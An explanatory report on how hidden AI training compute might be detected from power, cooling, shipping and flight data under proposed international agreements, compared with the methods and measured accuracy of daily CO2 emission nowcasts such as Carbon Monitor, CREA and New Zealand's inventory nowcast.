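# Detecting a hidden AI training buildup from power, cooling, shipping and flight data, and how accurate such estimates are

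## What a hidden training buildup would consume, and what indirect data could show

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips process a very large body of data, often for weeks or months, and adjust the numbers that make up the model. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Both take place in data centres, buildings full of computers that draw electricity, give off heat and depend on hardware from a handful of manufacturers. An outsider who cannot enter a data centre may still be able to work out what it contains from power records, satellite images of the cooling equipment, or shipping, flight and customs data. It is much less clear how well this works when the operator wants to keep the contents secret.

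Each of these is a proxy indicator, something measurable that moves with the quantity of interest and that an analyst uses in its place. Climate researchers use proxies to estimate national carbon dioxide emissions. Official figures are published long after the emissions occur, so projects such as Carbon Monitor estimate them within days or weeks from electricity generation, traffic and flights. An estimate of a present or very recent quantity, made before the official figure exists, is called a nowcast. Emissions nowcasts can be checked against the official figure once it is published, but estimates for an undeclared site (a computing facility that its operator has not reported to whoever is checking) can't be checked this way unless somebody finds the site.

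### Why anyone would look

The interest in finding such sites comes largely from proposals to limit AI training by international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft of such an agreement. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction from AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic, and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Within 120 days, every party would hand over a register of the location, type and number of chips in its larger groups of AI chips.

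Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist today. But any agreement to limit training would face the same problem as theirs, which is that it constrains only those who report honestly unless the parties can find what a register leaves out. Their draft assumes from the start that the United States and China will suspect each other of hiding chips.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres. They reason that the supply chain is narrow, covert sites may be hard to detect, and new training methods let many separate data centres act as one. These are good reasons to make outside observation a second line of defence, but it is still needed because tracking from the factory misses chips that left before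 tracking began. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million NVIDIA H100 chips into China.

### From chips to megawatts

The H100 is the field's usual yardstick. NVIDIA rates each chip at up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would draw up to 70 megawatts (MW), but the servers that house them also need power for ordinary processors, memory, storage and fans. NVIDIA's standard server holds eight H100s and has a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts (kW). That is 1.275 kW per chip, nearly twice the chip's own rating, so 100,000 chips need about 130 MW before any cooling of the building.

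Two further steps lead from the servers to the site as a whole. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of large AI sites, uses these formulas:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity used by the computing equipment alone. The factor of 1.14 in Epoch AI's *Methodology* covers network switches and other machines outside the servers, and brings the example to about 145 MW. PUE, power usage effectiveness, is a facility's total power divided by its IT power, so a PUE of 1.4 means that cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 40 percent. PUE is ordinarily an average over a period, but Epoch AI's method calls for the figure at full load, which it assumes is 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. The 100,000 chips would need a connection of roughly 175 to 205 MW.

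These figures are capacities, so a power meter at the site would usually record less. Epoch AI estimates that large AI sites use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, or between 100 and 165 MW in the example.

The overheads also change with size. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates the load of 16 H100s in an ordinary building. At about 80 percent of the server's rating, each chip draws 1 kW, for a total of 16 kW. Parshall then adds 60 percent for cooling, from a plausible range of 30 to 110 percent, which brings the load to 26 kW, about as much as 20 American households use.

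A buildup needs hardware as well as electricity. The 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 of NVIDIA's servers, which weigh up to 130 kg each. That makes up to about 1,600 tonnes of freight, not counting cables, chillers or transformers. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at around half a million dollars, so the chips alone would have cost about $3 billion.

Among AI data centers that companies build openly, the largest by power capacity in November 2026 is the New Carlisle, Indiana, site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The table compares the top three sites with the worked example. It lists their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it.

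| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Worked example | 145 | 100,000 | 1.45 |

The example has about a seventh of the IT power of the largest site. It would have matched the largest AI data centre in the world in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power has since doubled every seven months.

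The last column matters more for detection. Because newer chips do more computing per watt, an analyst can estimate power from chips more reliably than computing capacity from power. Even if an analyst knew that a building had 145 MW of IT power, it could hold 100,000 H100s or newer hardware with the computing capacity of 180,000 H100s. The power estimate is also uncertain, even for sites whose owners issue press releases and file for permits. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power for such sites to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, which for New Carlisle gives a range of 740 to 1,450 MW.

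The draft agreement defines an H100-equivalent by speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 989 trillion operations per second, while Epoch AI uses speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the format it believes most frontier training now uses. An H100 counts as one unit under both definitions, but the count for another chip can differ.

### Three tasks for indirect data

Detecting AI computing from outside can mean any of three tasks, and success at one carries over poorly to the others.

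Estimating a total is the closest to what emissions researchers do. Epoch AI takes chip sales from the manufacturers' financial documents, multiplies the number of each chip sold by its power rating, and multiplies the result by 2.5 to cover the other power a data centre needs. This calculation doesn't require knowing where any chip is. For one recent NVIDIA system, the multiplier is 2.44, which Epoch AI gets by multiplying factors of 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and 1.4 for the building.

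An accurate estimate of total IT power hardly helps to locate an unknown site. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, so an error of one percent is 151 MW, enough to hide the entire buildup in the worked example. The database covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing, with a range of 30 to 79 percent, although much of the remainder is probably just too small or too old for the list rather than hidden.

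Once a site has been declared or discovered, its operator may say that the chips there only run finished models, and the other parties will want to know whether that is true. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes one attempt to find out, in which a verifier must decide whether a training run is in progress using only a single stream of readings from a meter outside the operator's control.

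The distinction between the last two is standard in arms control. Parshall uses the terms completeness (the accounts include every chip that could train a model) and correctness (the declared chips do what their owner declared). The tasks also need different data. Readings every 15 minutes or every hour are enough for most of Parshall's search for hidden loads, whereas the meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* takes 20 readings a second in its standard set-up.

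Finding hidden sites looks like the first part of an agreement to fail as the permitted amount of computing shrinks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares it with tracking new chips and policing declared facilities, which get more expensive under a lower limit but do not fundamentally stop working, since the inspectors know which chips to watch. Searches get harder because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more ordinary buildings of that size. The paper puts the turning point for searches at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, for an operator who makes no effort to hide. It acknowledges that this number rests on a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better.

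### Measuring how good a search is

The detection rate is the share of real cases that a method flags. A single average rate can hide differences between large and small sites. In the research behind the 10 MW figure, Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that its detection rate in the test sample was 100 percent for data centres above 10 MW and zero for the four below that size.

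The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that a method flags. Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges can cause false alarms because they draw steady power day and night, much as AI chips do. If a search examines 1,000 such places and flags 20, its false-alarm rate is 2 percent.

The base rate is the proportion of real cases among everything examined. Suppose that ten sites out of 100,000 hide AI chips, a base rate of one in 10,000. With the same 2 percent false-alarm rate, inspectors would have to visit about 2,000 sites that hide no chips to find at most ten that do. A method that performs very well in a test where half the sites are data centres can therefore be nearly useless in a country where hardly any are.

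### How large is large

These rates are hard to interpret without knowing what size of site the search has to find, and proposals differ widely on this. The draft by Scher and colleagues would put every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on the register, a threshold that three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed. Koopmanschap and Barten compare this with other proposals, including *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, both from 2025, which set their limits in operations per second. The chip numbers below assume 16-bit arithmetic and would halve if the limits referred to 8-bit operations.

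| Rule | Limit | In H100s | Power of the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: register and monitor | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 20 kW |
| Miotti and colleagues: license | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 100 | 0.13 MW |
| Aguirre: license | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 1,000 | 1.3 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues: ban | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10,000 | 13 MW |
| Aguirre: ban | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 100,000 | 130 MW |

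Aguirre's ban applies only to sites at least as large as the worked example, which draws as much power as a town, while the register in the draft agreement also covers equipment small enough to fit in a back room.

The register's limit is low so that a single cluster below it is too slow to do much harm. Sixteen H100s at full rated speed need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban starts. A site with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ in under three hours. The proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would ban training runs at a threshold a thousand times higher, 10²⁷ FLOP. Parshall calculates that a violator would then need about 20,000 H100s running for two years, with a load of 32 MW.

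Those 20,000 chips could be split across many sites. In groups of 16, they would make 1,250 separate loads of 26 kW each, and somewhat more in practice, because splitting a training run wastes some computing. Satellites would readily pick out a single site with all the chips, but not sites this small. The draft agreement counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster wherever they are, so splitting them up would still be a violation, but this rule doesn't help inspectors find them.

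A treaty's limits would also have to tighten as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, which is one reason their draft restricts research as well as hardware. If that trend continued, a limit of 10,000 H100s would have to fall to about 1,100 within two years to keep covering the same abilities. Servers with that many chips would draw 1.4 MW, well below the size at which Clymer's program found anything.

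## How daily emissions estimates are built from electricity, traffic and trade data

Carbon Monitor, led by Zhu Liu at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has daily estimates of CO2 emissions from fossil fuel burning and cement production worldwide since 1 January 2019. Official inventories usually take about two years, and those of developing countries often take longer. *Carbon Monitor, a near-real-time daily dataset of global CO2 emission* (Liu, Ciais and colleagues, 2020) describes the original method, most of which is still in use. Some of the inputs are direct measurements and others are closer to educated guesses, but readers can't tell from the finished daily figures which kind was used.

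### Activity, emission factors and benchmarks

The starting point is a formula from the international guidelines for emissions inventories:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data are measured amounts of an emitting activity, such as coal burned or kilometres flown. The emission factor is the carbon dioxide released per unit of that activity. *CREA CO2 Tracker Methodology* (Thieriot and Myllyvirta, 2025) lists the emission factors used in a similar tracker for the European Union, including 92.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule of heat for hard coal and 55.7 for natural gas.

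Nobody measures the world's fuel use every day. Liu and colleagues get round this by relying on the fact that emission factors change slowly. The factor for coal changes by less than 2 percent a year worldwide, and those for oil and gas by much less, so nearly all the movement from one day to the next comes from activity. They therefore treat the factor as constant, and it drops out of the calculation:

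day's emissions = year's emissions × (day's activity ÷ year's activity)

An analyst scales the daily values to match a benchmark, which is a more complete estimate of the year's total emissions. The activity data therefore don't have to measure the emitting activity itself and can instead measure anything that rises and falls in proportion to it. For example, traffic congestion can stand in for petrol use. The drawback is that the daily data determine only how emissions vary over the year, while their overall level comes entirely from the benchmark. If a country's benchmark is 10 percent too low, every daily estimate will also be 10 percent too low.

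Hidden AI computing has no benchmark of this kind. The closest substitute is the number of chips sold, which covers declared and undeclared sites together.

Carbon Monitor's first benchmark was partly an estimate. Liu and colleagues took each country's 2018 total from EDGAR, an emissions database run by the European Commission's research centre, and applied a growth rate to estimate the 2019 total. They calculated China's rate from energy statistics. They had no growth estimate for Russia, Japan or Brazil, so they used the rest-of-world rate of 0.5 percent. They also assumed that each sector's share of a country's emissions had stayed the same since 2018. They then estimated daily emissions in 2020 by comparing activity with 2019.

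The table lists the main inputs of the 2020 method. The shares of world emissions are more recent and come from *Projection of global daily CO2 emissions in 2026* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

| Sector | Share in 2026 | Measured input | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 35.7% | Hourly or daily electricity generation | Constant emissions per unit of electricity |
| Industry | 32.7% | Monthly output | Daily output follows electricity generation |
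| Ground transport | 18.0% | Congestion in 416 cities | Congestion and car numbers are related as in Paris |
| Homes, offices and other fuel use | 9.0% | Air temperature | Heating rises in proportion to the cold |
| Aviation | 2.8% | Distance flown | Every aircraft emits the same per kilometre |
| International shipping | 1.7% | None from day to day | One percentage change applies to the whole period |

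Only power and aviation, with less than 40 percent of emissions between them, have daily measurements of the activity itself.

### Power stations and factories

Many grid operators publish how much electricity their power stations generate each hour or day. Liu and colleagues collected these figures for 29 countries. For the United States, India, Brazil and most of Europe, they counted only electricity from fossil fuels.

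Here is one day's estimate with round numbers. Suppose a country's fossil-fuelled power stations generate 400 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year and emit 340 million tonnes (Mt) of carbon dioxide. On a day when they generate 1.2 TWh, the estimate is:

340 Mt × (1.2 ÷ 400) = 1.02 Mt

The 1.2 TWh is measured, but the calculation also relies on an implicit average of 0.85 Mt per TWh, which would fit a country that gets three quarters of this electricity from coal, at 1.0 Mt per TWh, and a quarter from gas, at 0.4 Mt. If coal and gas each supplied half on the day in question, the true figure would be 0.84 Mt and the estimate would be 21 percent too high. For Russia and Japan, the 2020 version used total generation, including nuclear and hydroelectric power, so even a switch from coal to nuclear would have left the estimate unchanged.

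Daily data show events that annual totals smooth out. Li and colleagues report that India's power stations emitted about 5.3 Mt a day during a spell of regional heat on 17–28 June 2026, compared with about 4.3 Mt a day on the same dates in 2025.

Daily industrial emissions are harder to estimate because countries report factory output by the month at best. For China, Liu and colleagues used monthly production of steel, cement, chemicals and dozens of other goods. For other countries, they used a single monthly index of industrial production. They then divided each month's emissions among its days by assuming that industrial output is proportional to electricity generation, so a day with 3.5 percent of the month's electricity gets 3.5 percent of the month's industrial emissions.

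The daily industrial series therefore contains no daily information about industry. When a heatwave makes people switch on their air conditioners, the method assigns more of the month's steel production to the hot days. Monthly totals are unaffected, but the power and industry figures can't serve as independent evidence of what happened on a particular day.

### Road traffic

For road traffic, the project uses data from the navigation company TomTom, which publishes a congestion level for each city. This is the extra time that a trip takes compared with the same trip on clear roads, in percent. A congestion level of zero doesn't mean that the roads are empty, so Liu and colleagues needed a way to turn congestion into numbers of cars. They compared TomTom's figures for Paris with vehicle counts from about 60 of the city's roads and fitted an S-shaped curve:

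Q = a + b × Xᶜ ÷ (dᶜ + Xᶜ)

X is the congestion level and Q is the average number of vehicles. The fitted values are a = 100.87, b = 671.06, c = 1.98 and d = 6.49. At zero congestion, Q equals a, about 101 vehicles. As congestion increases, Q rises towards a + b, about 772.

The researchers then applied the Paris curve to all 416 cities, in 57 countries. They weighted each city by its road emissions, taken from a map for 2010, and used the result for the whole country, including motorways and villages. Mumbai, New Delhi, Bangalore and Pune represented all of India. Later products, including *Near-real-time estimates of daily CO2 emissions from 1500 cities worldwide* (2022), kept the same curve.

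*China daily CO2 emission estimates 2019–2025* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a curve of the same form fitted to traffic in Beijing. To show how much the choice of city matters, the table gives the traffic that each curve implies, as a percentage of its level at 30 percent congestion.

| Congestion level | Paris curve | Beijing curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 41 |
| 5% | 47 | 54 |
| 15% | 90 | 79 |
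| 30% | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 103 | 115 |

When congestion falls from 30 to 15 percent, estimated traffic falls by about 10 percent on the Paris curve and about 20 percent on the Beijing curve. Part of the difference may come from the congestion data, since the Beijing curve uses figures from the Chinese mapping service Amap, whose scale may not match TomTom's. Even so, the comparison suggests that a curve measured in one city can misestimate a change in traffic by a factor of two in another. The Paris curve is also nearly flat at high congestion, so a fall from 60 to 30 percent would lower the estimate by only 3 percent.

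### Aircraft and ships

The tracking service Flightradar24 uses a network of receivers to pick up ADS-B, the radio signal in which aircraft broadcast their position. Liu and colleagues took the shortest distance between the airports for each commercial flight, added up the distances and multiplied the total by a single emission factor. They calculated the factor by dividing their estimate of the sector's 2019 emissions, about 980 Mt, by the 67.91 billion kilometres flown that year (the paper has "million", evidently a slip), which gives about 14 kg of carbon dioxide per kilometre.

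This calculation counts a small regional aircraft and a large freighter the same, which doesn't distort the total as long as the mix of aircraft stays constant. The researchers assumed that the mix did not change between 2019 and 2020. That assumption is weak for 2020 because the pandemic grounded far more passenger flights than cargo flights. They also assumed that Flightradar24 missed the same share of flights in both years.

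The shipping estimate for 2020 used almost no data about ships. Liu and colleagues extended the trend in annual emissions from 2007–2018 to get a total for 2019 and spread it evenly over the year. They then reduced it by a single percentage for the first months of 2020. They used 15 percent in their first version and 25 percent, a figure taken from one news report, in the version a journal published later that year. The method did not use AIS, the signal that ships send out to broadcast their positions.

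The change from 15 to 25 percent hardly affected the world total. Shipping caused about 2 percent of emissions, so the total moved by 0.2 percentage points, compared with an estimated fall of 7.8 percent in all emissions. Readers interested in shipping, however, would have found a daily series that looked like the others but was based on a news story.

### Heating and the gas trade

Few countries publish daily figures for the fuel people burn at home, so Liu and colleagues estimated them from heating degree days, the number of degrees by which a day's average temperature falls below 18 °C, weighted by population. A day at 8 °C counts as ten degree days and a day at 13 °C as five, so the colder day gets twice the heating emissions. Cooking emissions stay the same regardless of the weather.

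To check whether people stuck at home during the 2020 lockdowns used more heating, the researchers looked at daily gas records for France, which had a strict lockdown. They found no significant change after allowing for temperature.

For the European Union and the United Kingdom, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Global daily CO2 emissions from 1970 to 2024*, use gas consumption records from network operators instead of temperature. Thieriot and Myllyvirta estimate gas consumption from the daily flows of gas across a country's borders, adjusted for gas entering or leaving storage. They use this estimate only for countries where it has closely followed official statistics, with an R² above 0.95, meaning that it accounts for more than 95 percent of the variation in the official figures. The Paris curve has not had to pass a similar test in most of the cities where it is used.

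### Countries that publish nothing

In 2020, the countries with daily power data accounted for a little over 70 percent of power-sector emissions. Liu and colleagues calculated the average change in power emissions during lockdowns in those countries, then applied it to each remaining country from the date its lockdown began. If a country had no lockdown, they left its emissions unchanged.

They treated road traffic similarly, giving countries without TomTom data the average pattern of countries that had it. *Carbon Monitor Europe, near-real-time daily CO2 emissions for 27 EU countries* (2022) does the same for Croatia, Cyprus and Malta.

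Filling in a country's missing figures with the average of other countries is a reasonable way to complete a world total, because errors in different countries partly cancel out. It would be useless for finding a hidden buildup, because a country estimated this way will always look ordinary, whatever is happening there. A government hiding a buildup also has good reason to stop publishing its figures.

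Data can also disappear for unrelated reasons. Carbon Monitor once estimated American road and air traffic from a monthly US Energy Information Administration report on fuel sales. The updates stopped in October 2022 and never resumed, so the researchers switched to TomTom and Flightradar24.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

The basic calculation has changed little, but there is much more data. The long series by Li and colleagues uses electricity data from 38 countries and industrial data from 76. It also extends the daily estimates back to 1970, when no daily activity data of this kind existed. For most sectors, the researchers trained a machine-learning model on data from 2019–2024 to predict how emissions vary within a month with the weather, the day of the week and public holidays, then used it to split older monthly totals into daily values. These older values are estimates for a typical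 day with that weather, so they can't show an event that the model's inputs don't include.

A database of individual power plants appears at first to be the most detailed product. *Global near-real-time daily emissions of atmospheric pollutants from power plants* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines nearly three million generation records from 57 countries with the location and capacity of more than 10,000 plants. Those countries produce about 81 percent of the world's fossil-fuelled electricity. The database covers air pollutants such as sulphur dioxide rather than carbon dioxide, but the calculation works the same way.

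The daily figures for each plant are not measurements of that plant. The researchers calculate a country's emissions for each fuel and divide them among its plants by size:

plant's emissions = country's emissions × (plant's capacity ÷ total capacity)

The database assigns a plant with 1 percent of the country's coal capacity 1 percent of the country's coal emissions every day, including days when the plant is shut for repairs. This is useful for studying regional air quality. But if one plant ran harder to supply a new data centre, the database would spread the extra emissions over every plant in the country that burns the same fuel.

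The daily series for China by Huang and colleagues uses more local data. It covers 31 provinces up to the end of 2025 and is benchmarked to China's official inventory for 2021. For power, the researchers split the national total among provinces in proportion to their monthly generation from fossil fuels, then use the daily coal consumption of major power plants to distribute each month's emissions across its days. They have coal data for 25 provinces and apply the average pattern to the other six.

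The industry estimates use monthly steel and cement production, with daily variation from a commercial satellite service. Steel and cement account for 66 percent of industry's energy-related emissions in the benchmark year, so their combined emissions are divided by 0.66 to get the total. This assumes that emissions from all other industry change in proportion to those from steel and cement, which is doubtful in a country where building is slowing while other manufacturing grows. The domestic aviation estimates use a constant factor per flight instead of per kilometre, so a short flight counts as much as one across the country.

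Such choices affect the results. Huang and colleagues estimate that China's emissions fell by 28 Mt in 2025, compared with a fall of 99 Mt in the global Carbon Monitor series.

Carbon Monitor warns on its website that past values will change as new data come in and the methods improve. The latest annual figures are also partly forecast. For their 2026 projection, Li and colleagues had activity data up to 30 September and estimated the last 92 days with a statistical model of trends, seasons and weekdays. Those days account for 9.7 of the year's projected 38.0 billion tonnes.

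### Nowcasts fitted to past inventories

Carbon Monitor needs only one benchmark year and a physical reason to think that emissions rise and fall with the proxy. Another approach is to fit a statistical model to many years of official figures to find which indicators would have predicted them.

Garrón and Ramos (2025), in *High-frequency Density Nowcasts of U.S. State-Level Carbon Dioxide Emissions*, built a model to nowcast emissions for the 50 US states and the District of Columbia. Official state emissions figures come out about two years and three months after the end of the year they cover. Energy-use figures take about 18 months, while several economic indicators are available within one to three months.

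The model first predicts annual growth in energy use per person from quarterly personal income, monthly electricity sales and a weekly index of economic conditions. A year has 52 weekly values, and a model that gave each its own weight could easily fit chance patterns, so Garrón and Ramos require the weights to follow a smooth curve with only a few parameters. The model then converts growth in energy use into growth in emissions, producing a range of outcomes with their probabilities. Garrón and Ramos tested the model on 2009–2018, giving it only the data that would have been available on each date.

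New Zealand's nowcast makes more use of trade data. *Dynamic Nowcast of the New Zealand Greenhouse Gas Inventory* (Jones, Chorley and colleagues, 2024) estimates all greenhouse gases from energy and agriculture, which together cause 90 percent of the country's emissions. The nowcast produces a new estimate of the past 365 days' emissions every day, with a delay of about two months, while the official inventory is 15 to 27 months out of date.

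The researchers use four indicators for energy: fuel and electricity use, traffic, the emissions of newly registered vehicles, and coal production. The six for agriculture are the number of dairy cattle, meat production, fertiliser imports and three categories of food exports. Although the estimates are daily, some of the data behind them are much older. The cattle count, for example, is updated once a year, and they use the last value until a new one arrives.

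The export figures are also in dollars, which is a common problem with trade data. Meat exports tend to be higher when the recorded weight of meat production is lower. Jones and colleagues suggest that prices may be the reason, or that the production figures cover too few facilities. An analyst who read the export figures as quantities would get the direction of change wrong.

The model was trained on only 31 annual values from New Zealand's emissions inventory, covering 1990 to 2020. Its roughly 200 decision trees each sort those years into groups with similar indicators. To make an estimate, the model finds the groups that match current conditions and averages their emissions. Because an average always lies within the range of the values averaged, the model can't produce an estimate above the highest or below the lowest of the 31 values.

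## How accurate the emissions estimates have proved

Researchers can test an emissions nowcast by calculating an uncertainty range from the quality of its inputs, by seeing how much the estimate changes when fuller data arrive, or by comparing it with other groups' figures. The results are very good for the annual total of a large, well-documented economy. Early estimates for the European Union typically change by about a quarter of a percent once fuller data are available. The errors are far larger for single provinces and sectors, and nobody knows how large they are for single days.

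### Carbon Monitor's own figures

Carbon Monitor's researchers gave some of the uncertainty figures for their 2020 dataset as one sigma and others as two sigma. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value should lie within the one-sigma range about 68 percent of the time and within the two-sigma range, which is twice as wide, about 95 percent of the time.

| Sector | Uncertainty | Level | Basis |
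|---|---|---|---|
| Power | ±14% | Unspecified | Past changes in the fuel mix and in coal's emission factor |
| Industry in China | ±20% | One sigma | How well monthly statistics predict annual emissions |
| Homes and offices | ±40% | Two sigma | Fuel records from several European countries |
| International shipping | ±13% | Unspecified | A 2014 study by the International Maritime Organization |

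The figure for homes and offices looks the worst but is the best supported, because the researchers compared their estimates with actual fuel use. The shipping figure is the least supported, because it describes an annual inventory built from ship data, whereas Carbon Monitor estimated 2020 shipping emissions by reducing a trend line by a percentage taken from a news report. For road traffic, the researchers checked the curve they had fitted in Paris against traffic in two other cities and left further checks for later.

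The uncertainty for the world total comes from the standard formula in the international inventory guidelines. The formula squares each sector's error in tonnes, adds the squares and takes the square root. The result is smaller than the sum of the errors because an overestimate in one sector often offsets an underestimate in another.

A rough calculation at one sigma shows the effect. It halves the 40 percent for homes and offices to 20, applies the Chinese industrial figure to the whole world, and treats the power and shipping figures as one sigma. Power caused 39 percent of emissions in the 2020 dataset, so an error of 14 percent in that sector is 5.5 percent of the world total. The same step gives 5.6 for industry (28 percent of emissions), 2.0 for homes and offices (10 percent) and 0.3 for shipping (2 percent). Together:

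√(5.5² + 5.6² + 2.0² + 0.3²) ≈ 8.1

These four sectors cause 79 percent of emissions, so an error of 8.1 percent of the world total is about 10 percent of their combined emissions, which is lower than the percentage error for any one sector. If the errors were all in the same direction, they would add up to 13.4 percent of the world total, or 17 percent of the four sectors' emissions.

The formula assumes that errors in different sectors are independent, which isn't quite true here. Carbon Monitor uses the same electricity data for power and daily industrial emissions, so a mistake in one day's data affects both sectors. The conventional inventories it starts from are also uncertain, with published ranges for annual global emissions running from ±6 to ±10 percent at two sigma.

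None of these figures applies to a single day. The researchers say they cannot estimate daily uncertainty because most of their inputs exist in only one version, so they have nothing to compare them with. They also don't know whether the daily errors are random or systematic, which makes a large difference to monthly totals. Independent random errors of 10 percent a day would shrink to about 2 percent in a 30-day total, but if every day's estimate were 10 percent too low, the total would also be 10 percent too low.

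### How far early estimates move

CREA, the research organisation behind the EU tracker, measured the error of its nowcast by rerunning it for 2020–2024 with only the data that would have been available at the time. It used typical publication delays to work out which data would have existed at each month-end, then ran its current method on them. It compared the results for each year with later estimates based on the data available at the end of January two years later (January 2022 for 2020), when reported figures had replaced more of the modelled ones.

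| CREA estimate for the EU | Typical revision | Largest revision |
|---|---|---|
| Annual emissions, published in January | 0.23% | 0.55% |
| First-half emissions, published in September | 0.39% | 0.54% |
| Annual change on the previous year | 0.21 points | 0.53 points |
| First-half change on the previous year | 0.40 points | 0.69 points |

No revision turned a rise into a fall or the reverse. Based on this record, CREA's January 2026 estimate that EU emissions fell by 0.8 percent in 2025 should still show a fall after revision, although the size of the fall could easily change by a quarter.

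The test somewhat favors the method because CREA used today's versions of the input data, which left out the effect of any corrections statistical offices have made since first publication. The later estimates also come from the same method, so comparing them with the earlier ones would not reveal an error built into it. CREA says small revisions do not prove accuracy.

Its comparison with nine outside datasets for 1990–2024 shows differences that the revisions do not capture. CREA's annual totals differ by an average of 2.02 percent from the Global Carbon Budget, a yearly compilation by an international group of researchers, which is about nine times the typical revision. Part of the gap arises because CREA counts only fuel burning, while the Global Carbon Budget includes some emissions from industrial processes. The two agree better on whether emissions rose or fell, matching in 32 of 34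 years.

Early figures for China have moved much further. According to Carbon Brief's *Why China’s CO2 emissions grew less than feared in 2019* (2020), monthly data suggested that the country's emissions grew by 4 to 5 percent in 2019. The first full-year statistics, released in February 2020, indicated growth of less than 2 percent, a difference of at least 200 million tonnes (Mt). Carbon Monitor's researchers used 2.6 percent for their dataset.

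Hu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Notable uncertainties in near real-time CO2 emission estimates in China*, made near-real-time estimates from different sources, including annual bulletins and monthly statistics. As their title indicates, the choice of early data makes such estimates uncertain. Carbon Monitor's researchers had earlier found that monthly Chinese statistics account for 88 to 98 percent of the variation in the annual ones, depending on the series, with coal production the lowest. They attributed the rest to frequent revisions after first publication.

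### Tests against official figures

Researchers can test models fitted to past inventories more directly, by withholding some official figures and comparing them with the model's estimates. Jones and colleagues did this 30 times for New Zealand, each time withholding six of the 31 years. The average error was 3.2 percent for energy and 1.3 percent for agriculture. Errors in individual rounds ranged from 1.6 to 5.6 percent for energy and from 0.5 to 4.0 percent for agriculture.

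The model's average error in the hidden years was 3.2 percent. Repeating the previous year's figure would not be much worse, since New Zealand's energy emissions typically change by about 4.1 percent from one year to the next. Jones and colleagues instead compare that change with a typical model error of 1.7 percent, which is more favourable to the model but well below its average error in the hidden years. The model estimated that energy emissions rose by 0.99 percent in 2021, which is less than a third of that average error, so even the direction of the change is doubtful.

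For the US states, Garrón and Ramos report errors only relative to a simple benchmark, each state's historical pattern of growth. They score the whole range of outcomes the model predicts, and a lower score means the range was closer to what happened. In early February, when almost no data for the current year exist, the model's score is only 2 percent better than the benchmark's. By December it is 24 percent better, but for about a tenth of the states the gain is still under 3 percent at the end of the year. These scores show that timely data help, but they don't give the percentage error of a typical nowcast.

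Garrón and Ramos also ran the model on 2019–2021, which includes the pandemic. Weekly and monthly indicators helped more than in normal years, but adding quarterly personal income made the nowcasts worse than the benchmark. Income had followed energy use for decades but stopped doing so in the pandemic, when a quick estimate was most useful, probably because government relief payments raised incomes while people were travelling less.

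### Carbon Monitor's China series against other inventories

Huang and colleagues compared their national totals for China with six other inventories, matching the categories of emissions where they could. One of the six, China's official inventory, matches theirs in 2021 because they scaled their series to it. The table shows the other five.

| Inventory | Years | Carbon Monitor's difference from it |
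|---|---|---|
| CEADs, an academic database of Chinese emissions | 2019–2022 | −0.9% to +1.7% |
| Global Carbon Budget | 2019–2025 | −2.8% to +2.0% |
| EDGAR | 2019–2025 | +5.5% to +7.4% |
| MEIC, from Tsinghua University | 2019–2023 | +7.3% to +9.6% |
| Energy Institute | 2019–2025 | +7.7% to +11.7% |

The gap with the Global Carbon Budget is small, but it changes by nearly five percentage points within seven years, so the two series differ in growth as well as level. A constant gap would barely affect trends, since it would apply equally to every year.

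An inventory's total can depend more on which emissions it includes than on how accurately they were measured. EDGAR's total is well below Carbon Monitor's in this table, but it is the highest of the six inventories that Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined in *A comparative analysis of China's anthropogenic CO2 emissions (2000–2023)*. The six inventories average 12.03 billion tonnes for 2023, close to Carbon Monitor's 12.15 billion. The two studies probably counted different categories of EDGAR's emissions.

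### Smaller areas, larger errors

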